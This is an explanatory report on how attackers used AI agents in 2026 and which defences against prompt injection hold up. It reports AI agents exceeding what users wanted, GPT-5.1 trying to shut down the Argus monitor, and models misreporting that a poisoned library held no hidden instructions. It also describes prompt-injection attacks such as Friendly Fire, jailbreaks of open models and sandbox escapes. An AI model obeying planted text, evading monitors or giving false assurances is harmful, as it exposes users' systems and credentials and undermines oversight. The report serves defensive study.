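A campaign from early 2026 gives some idea of what a weak attacker could do with AI outside the laboratory. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February, they broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries by finding login pages open to the internet and trying common passwords. They used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write most of their tools. At several organisations, they copied the internal network's entire database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

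Guessing passwords has never taken much skill, so the number of firewalls the attacker broke into is less impressive than what they did afterwards. AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. They could not repair exploits that didn't work, and they moved on from organisations that had patched their systems. They also left their plans and their victims' data on a public server, where Amazon's investigators found them. An agent from late 2026 could probably repair many of those exploits, but it would have to find a new flaw to break into a patched system.

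*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier by the end of 2025. The study drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because they already had ready-made scripts. The criminals who used AI for programming were mostly skilled already, and used it for routine work such as checking errors.

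Hughes and colleagues also argue that technical skill matters less to a criminal business than administration, dealing with customers, and getting the money out. Newcomers learn the trade from other criminals, and value the companionship as much as the knowledge. If they are right, an attacker who wants to be paid has to do more than choose a target and direct an agent. Someone who only wants to cause damage can skip most of that extra work.

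Their data predates the agents that solved the RAND challenges, and they did not study states or organised crime groups. Attackers can also automate some of the administrative work. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and pass their identity checks, then kept the verified accounts for later.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied what attackers ask a model to do by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

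Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to prepare attacks by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, people used Claude less for phishing, which gets an attacker into a system, and more for finding accounts inside a network they had already entered.

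Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of techniques an attacker uses is now a poor indicator of how dangerous the attacker is. The least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built a program to link the techniques together.

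These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and that contained enough detail for the researchers to identify the techniques. They therefore don't show what share of attackers use AI, what undetected attackers do, or how many people carried out attacks that they could not have managed alone. The study probably also left out many beginners whom Claude failed to help, since someone who tried two things and gave up would have left little to classify. Their absence would make unskilled attackers look more like skilled ones than they are. The study also counts only the techniques for which people used Claude, so an expert who used other techniques without Claude would look less versatile than they were.

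The rise from 33% to 56% is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of it. The score goes up when the model contributes more, so it could also have risen as Claude improved, even if the attackers were the same people. The study has no pre-AI figures to show that breadth was ever a good sign of danger. The researchers say only that using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years ago.

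### Small teams and unskilled people

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. An example of speed is an attacker who went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An example of scale is a lone activist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Depth seems to mean how far AI takes the attacker into difficult technical work, such as finding unknown flaws.

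Anthropic can observe what these people did with AI, but it has to estimate what they would have done without it. Unlike a randomised trial, an investigation has no control group to compare them with.

The most prominent case is GTG-10007, the espionage group whose AI agents searched network equipment for flaws. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan, China. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It stole student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems, and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product that companies use to detect intruders.

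Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the hacking to two undergraduates. The students weren't novices. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case is good evidence that people early in a hacking career can now do work that used to require senior specialists, but it doesn't show what an untrained person could do.

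CyberScoop's headline phrase "small actors" fits the evidence better than Anthropic's claim about sophistication. A few people can now do the work of a large team, but they may still be highly skilled. GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group, and Anthropic's findings on GTG-20006 match public reports that link it to Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian espionage group. Even the lone activist Anthropic calls GTG-50029 built a custom tool to search for exposed keys and used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but does not establish what the activist could do before.

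The better evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from attacks by criminals the company links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They gave Claude broad goals, such as finding out which systems a stolen password could unlock, and left it to study the network, write the scripts and keep trying. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. Attackers used to need that knowledge to find the valuable data, but here the agent supplied it.

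### Bans, public tools and open models

Unskilled people will probably struggle to copy the most notable campaigns, because GTG-1002 needed expertise to build its attack program and model developers can detect and ban attackers, though both obstacles are getting easier to avoid.

According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used attack frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI. These programs do much of what GTG-1002 had to build its own software to do. Any number of less skilled attackers can therefore use one expert's work, as has long been true of malware.

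A banned attacker loses one account and can steal others. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing its requests with those of the keys' real owners. Safeguards still have some effect, as the refusals in the RAND trial showed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards. This is probably more because the safeguards worked than because attackers escaped notice, since the company caught so many attackers on its other models.

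An attacker can avoid the developer by using an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can often train away a model's refusals, though they may not need to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

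Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July, estimated a gap of four to seven months for the leading open models of that time, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the estimates don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

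Single benchmarks can give a different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks but worse on the simulated networks. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved the RAND challenges, so GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, probably already has most of the skill those challenges require. GLM-5.3 can do harder work. When Epoch AI had it study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, it produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

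If open models stayed six to seven months behind closed ones, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. But AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

Criminals have noticed these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence of attacks, since Hughes and colleagues found much more talk about AI on such forums than use of it. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some technical knowledge, although an attacker can rent both.

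### When does an attack pay?

Cheaper attacks can increase the amount of crime even if no new people learn to attack. If *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from a successful attack and *C* the cost of an attempt, an attack pays on average when

*p* × *G* > *C*

which is the same as saying that *G* must be greater than *C* / *p*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest network cost $168. Suppose that an attack on a real company costs the same and has a 2% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. The attacker would need an average of 50 attempts per success, costing $8,400, so the attacks would be profitable if each success brought in more than that. The table shows how this threshold changes under other illustrative assumptions.

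| Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $168 for the model | 2% | $8,400 |
| $168 for the model | 0.2% | $84,000 |
| $168 for the model and $500 in other expenses | 2% | $33,400 |
| $20,000 for a human team | 2% | $1,000,000 |

A human team with these costs would have to concentrate on large companies, while an agent could profitably attack a dental practice. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make "previously marginal targets viable". Shao (2026) explains in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that skilled hackers used to choose valuable victims because each attack took so much effort. Cheaper attacks would widen the range of targets even if every attacker were an expert, though Shao attributes the change to attacks needing less expertise.

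The $168 covers only the use of the model in a test without active defenders, so in some respects it is too low for a real attack. A criminal also has to pay for servers, spend time on extortion, share the proceeds with whoever launders them, and risk prison. Whether an attack is worthwhile will increasingly depend on these other expenses, work and risks, because cheaper models don't reduce them much.

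But the model itself could cost far less. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but 1,000 attempts at that price would cost $1,190, so a single success that brought in more than that would cover the model's cost.

Attackers can also gain more from each successful break-in. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a company that supplies software over the internet, then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud services, covering over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all the work.

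With the earlier figures, a break-in that exposes 200 customers would pay for itself if each customer's data were worth more than $42 on average, ignoring the cost of extracting it. Criminals robbed companies through their suppliers long before they had agents, as in the 2013 Target breach. But a person had to search each customer's data for anything worth selling or holding to ransom, and small customers were often not worth the time. An agent can do this search for very little money, so a small business may now lose its data because of a supplier's weak security, even if no criminal would have bothered to attack it directly.

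## Which defences break the chain, and where do they fall short?

No current defence reliably stops an outsider from hijacking an agent that reads untrusted text and runs commands. Several defences block many attacks, and others limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. Both kinds work only on an agent the defender controls. If the attacker runs their own agent, the victim has to rely on the model's provider and ordinary network security.

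The most useful comparison of defences is in the November 2026 paper by Kashyap and colleagues, who gave a simple coding agent real shell access and tested it on up to 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. The table shows the results with GPT-5.1, which obeyed nearly every planted instruction without a defence. The researchers designed both Argus and the test.

| Defence | Attacks that failed | False alarms on harmless tasks | Tasks completed |
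|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | n/a | 98.4% |
| Labels marking outside text as untrusted | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| A standing instruction to ignore commands in outside text | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel, a filter | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100% |
| CaMeL, a redesigned agent | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus, a monitor in the operating system | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |

### Before the agent obeys

Developers can train a model to follow its owner and ignore instructions in outside content. This requires nothing from the user and probably explains most of the difference between models in how often attacks succeed. With no other defence, the same attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time against GPT-5.1 but only 8.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7. Customers can't add this training to a commercial model because the developer keeps the weights. The developer also has to repeat the training for each new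 model.

Adding a warning to the prompt is much easier, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. Tenet Security's tests with false error reports had the same result.

Filters examine outside text before the model reads it. DataSentinel withholds documents that it classifies as malicious. It stopped about a fifth of the attacks but also raised false alarms on about a fifth of the harmless tasks, partly because it classifies each document without access to the user's request. *CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a more selective filter for source code, which neutralises suspicious fragments and keeps the rest usable. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code adds a warning to suspicious text instead of withholding it, so a false alarm disrupts the user's work very little, but the model still has to act on the warning. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that classifiers can also fail when attackers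 adapt to them.

CaMeL redesigns the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the part that plans. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a policy. A planted sentence might corrupt the extracted information, but it can't add a step to the plan. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because permission comes from the person making the request.

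*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) says that this approach "fundamentally eliminates" the use of prompt injection to gain privileges. In Kashyap and colleagues' test, though, CaMeL stopped only a little over half the attacks. The test was partly unfair because 15 of the attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. CaMeL is also poorly suited to coding agents. Their main tool is a shell, so permission to use it allows a wide range of actions, and they often can't plan a repair until they have read the bug report.

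CaMeL also completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and developers adding it to an existing agent have to rebuild the software that connects the model to its tools.

### Before the command runs

#### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. This limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent, however the attack is worded. *Authority Is Not a String* applies the principle to systems with several agents by giving each agent its own permissions and checking every tool call against them. A single policy for the whole task would give an agent that only reads bug reports the same permissions as the one that edits the code.

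Google Cloud recommends that agents reviewing code have their own accounts, separate from any employee's, and short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review. An attacker who hijacked such an agent could not use its token to change the company's other code.

It is hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) checks which ones are needed by removing one at a time and seeing whether the software the agent writes still passes its tests. Somebody has to do this for each kind of task, which helps explain why so many people let an agent use their own account. Least privilege is also limited in programming, because even the smallest workable set of permissions usually includes permission to run programs.

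#### Human approval and its automatic replacement

An agent can ask its owner before each command, but this helps only if the owner reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

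The testers were not working on their own projects, where programmers may be more careful. But the decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Asking less often might help. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these requests with an "auto mode" by default for most of Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks each risky action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Text planted in that content therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's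 explanations can't sway it. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check then reasons about them.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic therefore still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

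Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because a similar mode in Codex reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

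All these figures come from a company explaining why it changed its own product, but the testers' results are hard to dismiss and suggest that a good classifier is safer than a tired person.

#### Rules on what the agent may install

A person or a classifier can judge the wording of an install command, but the wording doesn't show what the package contains. By default, Anthropic's classifier lets the agent install packages the project already lists, but worms such as ChainDrop poison packages that projects already use. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan argues that a system that enforces rules on agents still needs information about what it lets through.

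After the intrusion in which a coding assistant recommended a poisoned package, Mandiant recommended three controls:

1. *Checksums and allowlists.* Software in the editor and the command line checks every package an AI recommends against a list of approved packages and against a checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. *Secrets out of reach.* The company keeps passwords, access keys and long-lived tokens where editor extensions can't read them.
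3. *Internal package repositories.* Programmers' computers may download packages only from a repository the company controls, and the network blocks other sources.

Mandiant reports no measurements of how well these controls work, but its case gives some idea. An allowlist would have stopped the first poisoned package unless somebody had already approved it. If the GitHub tokens had been out of reach, it would have been harder for the attacker to release the worm into the company's repositories. But the second employee's infection came from one of the company's own packages, which an internal repository would probably have supplied as trusted.

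A checksum proves that a package is the one somebody approved, not that it is safe. Someone also has to review each new version, which slows programmers down. An internal repository can instead hold back every new release for a day or two, giving others time to discover a problem. The poisoned Nx packages were available for four hours and the altered version of Cline for about eight, so a one-day delay would have kept both out. The delay would also leave known flaws unpatched for longer, unless the company exempted urgent fixes.

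### After the command runs

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent's sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Without limits on connections, a hijacked agent could send out the login keys it finds. It could also escape from a sandbox that doesn't limit file access, and then connect anywhere.

In the earlier bug-report example, a sandbox that allowed connections only to the company's repository would have stopped the attacker's program from reaching its server, even if the agent had started the program.

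Sandboxes can also reduce how often an agent interrupts the user, since an agent needs less supervision when it can do less harm. Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. However, somebody has to set up and maintain the sandbox, configuring it for each new tool or website that the agent needs.

Some sandboxes cover less than users may assume. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file tools or connected tool servers, and restricting those requires running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. It also warns that an agent with any network access can still leak what it can read, and that an agent with permission to edit a project can still damage it. Sandboxes also have bugs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers found ways out of Claude Code's sandbox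 this year, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a maximum-severity flaw in the execution limits of Google's Gemini CLI. Vendors can patch such flaws, unlike the model's tendency to obey planted text.

#### Monitoring from inside the operating system

Argus watches what the agent's programs do rather than what the model reads or writes. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet, however the attacker worded the instruction that led to it.

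When a task begins, Argus records what the user typed. A language model lists the files and websites the user named and what the user asked the agent to do with them. Argus then discards any permission to change or delete a file unless the user's words support it. The agent may also work freely in its project folder and connect to sites on a company-approved list. Nothing the agent reads later can add to these permissions.

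Argus then follows the agent's process and every program it starts. It lets most actions go ahead immediately but checks four kinds before allowing them: sending data over the network, changing files outside the project, deleting files that existed before the session, and sending signals to unrelated programs, for example to shut them down. It first compares the action with the user's permissions. If they don't cover it, a second, smaller model judges whether the task requires it. Argus also marks any program that has read a password or key, and any program that receives data from a marked program. Marked programs can send data only to destinations the user named, unless the second model approves another.

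If Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task. After ten rejections, Argus ends the session.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against four models. The researchers ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Without Argus | With Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
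| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Kashyap and colleagues report a 74.1% average success rate for the Argus defence, but this includes attacks that the models would have refused without it. The models alone refused about 45% on average, so Argus stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

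The figures for GPT-5.1 also need a correction. The figure with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to shut down the monitor, while the figure without Argus excludes them. If both excluded them, the attack success rate with Argus would be 44.1%. Argus's lead over CaMeL is also small, at eight attacks out of 126, and could easily be due to chance.

Argus did best against the attacks most relevant to malware. It cut the success rate from 100% to zero when planted text told GPT-5.1 to execute an attacker's commands. That result comes from only 15 attacks on one model, because the other models already refused nearly all of them. Argus did much worse when an attack used the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work. Between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded against every model except Opus 4.7.

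The average share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Attaching Argus to an agent took about 21 milliseconds, not including the time an action waits while the second model checks it. The prototype works only on Linux and can't connect the actions of several agents running separately. It also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. In the bug-report example, Argus would probably let the agent add the attacker's line to AGENTS.md, because that file is in the project folder.

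#### Revoking stolen credentials

If these defences fail, the owner can still revoke the stolen credentials, but most victims of the Nx attack were slow to do so, and Cline revoked the wrong token. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem because they expire even if nobody notices the theft.

But revocation doesn't bring back stolen data, and it may come too late to stop a worm as fast as ChainDrop. A company that revokes its tokens automatically at the first sign of theft has a better chance, but some false alarms will stop its programmers from working.

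### Defences against an attacker's own agent

If an attacker's agent uses a commercial model, the provider can train the model to refuse attacks, run classifiers on requests, and ban accounts.

SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) objects that nearly all such measures are reactive. It cites the 2025 "vibe hacking" case, in which one person used Claude Code against 17 organisations over about three months before Anthropic stopped the operation. The criticism is fair for bans, but refusals take effect before any harm, and they slowed people down in the RAND trial. Attackers have also prepared for bans. Mandiant found them opening accounts automatically and sharing pools of accounts through relay servers. It suggests that providers look for the relays' network infrastructure.

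Providers can also see signs of AI use that victims can't. Check Point's *AI Security, 2026* (2026) examines cases in which criminals used AI to breach government agencies. In most of them, the AI's role came to light through the attackers' mistakes or the provider's monitoring, not through anything the victims detected.

None of these measures work on an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. A provider's classifiers and bans work because every request passes through its computers under some account. A downloaded model runs on hardware that the attacker owns or rents, so the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. The attacker can also train away the model's refusals. A company that rents out the hardware could close a customer's account, but it would first have to learn what the customer was doing. Because the best open models are only months behind the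 best closed ones, provider measures mostly delay misuse.

The victim's own network is therefore the only place where defenders can stop an attacker's agent whichever model it uses. The basic measures are installing security fixes, requiring a second login step, and separating important systems from the rest. These still work against many automated attacks. In the AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate firewalls, for example, the attacker gave up on patched systems.

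But defenders now have less time. In the marimo case, the attacker took a database in under an hour, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late. Mandiant recommends an "always-on, machine-speed defense", in which software investigates suspicious activity and can respond without waiting for a person. As with automatic revocation, mistakes by the software can interrupt ordinary work.

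Defenders also need to look at what a program does, not just what it looks like, which is why Google Cloud recommends monitoring behaviour. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos reports that in May 2026 it found about a dozen of an attacker's agents at work inside a customer's network. The agents were writing malware and testing it against three security products, and they produced more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware. Sophos says that the methods were not new, but that the agents had reduced weeks of work to days.

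There is little measured evidence of how well automated defence works against automated attack, and even AISI's Zero Energy test had nobody defending the network.

### Should anyone use these agents on untrusted data?

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack they call Friendly Fire. A user asks a coding agent to check a public code library for security problems, and text planted in the library leads the agent to run an attacker's program. The Hacker News reports that the same text worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in modes where a classifier approves commands. In some runs, the newer models detected a problem with the program but still ran it.

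Sonnet 5 had resisted every attack in Trajectory Labs' test in the same mode. The most likely reason is that those attacks aimed at goals such as data theft and fraud, while running a program can look like a normal part of a security check.

The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also execute arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems (including the computer it runs on) or inform safety-critical decisions. It also wants organisations to keep such agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. The institute argues that developers can't fix the problem in the model, and that human approval isn't enough because people under pressure stop checking. Anthropic's experiment with testers supports the point about human approval.

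The demonstration took place in a laboratory, and The Hacker News knew of no real attack using the method. At the time, users had to switch on the automatic mode, but Anthropic began making it the default five weeks later, so many more people now use it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes a reply from Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI. He agrees that no model update will solve the problem, but he blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. He thinks companies should separate these powers and add stronger controls while the agent runs, rather than stop using agents for defence.

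Mahammadli's proposal is a form of layered defence, which can work even if every layer is imperfect. Suppose an attack fools the agent with probability *p*, and two further layers miss it with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂. If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

*p* × *m*₁ × *m*₂

Multiplying illustrative values of 5%, 11% and 10% gives about one attempt in 1,800. But layers that make similar judgements tend to fail together. In Friendly Fire, the same planted material fooled both the agent and the classifier, so the second layer added little protection. A sandbox is a better second layer because its limits apply whether or not the command looks harmless. In the setup the researchers tested, the program ran outside any sandbox.

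Refusing to use agents also has drawbacks. Mandiant points out that AI models can now find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks at machine speed, while security teams are already stretched. Defenders who gave up agents would have to do by hand what attackers have automated. The US government and the AI companies are encouraging defenders to use agents for the same reason.

The institute's advice is sound for an agent that runs on a programmer's own computer with all of the programmer's credentials. It goes too far if it also rules out running an agent in a disposable virtual machine with no secrets and no network connection. A hijacked agent could do little damage there, and security researchers have long studied real malware in such machines.

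The disposable machine would not make the agent's conclusions reliable, though. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the poisoned library contained hidden instructions, both answered no. A team that uses an agent to vet outside code would therefore need another check before installing it.
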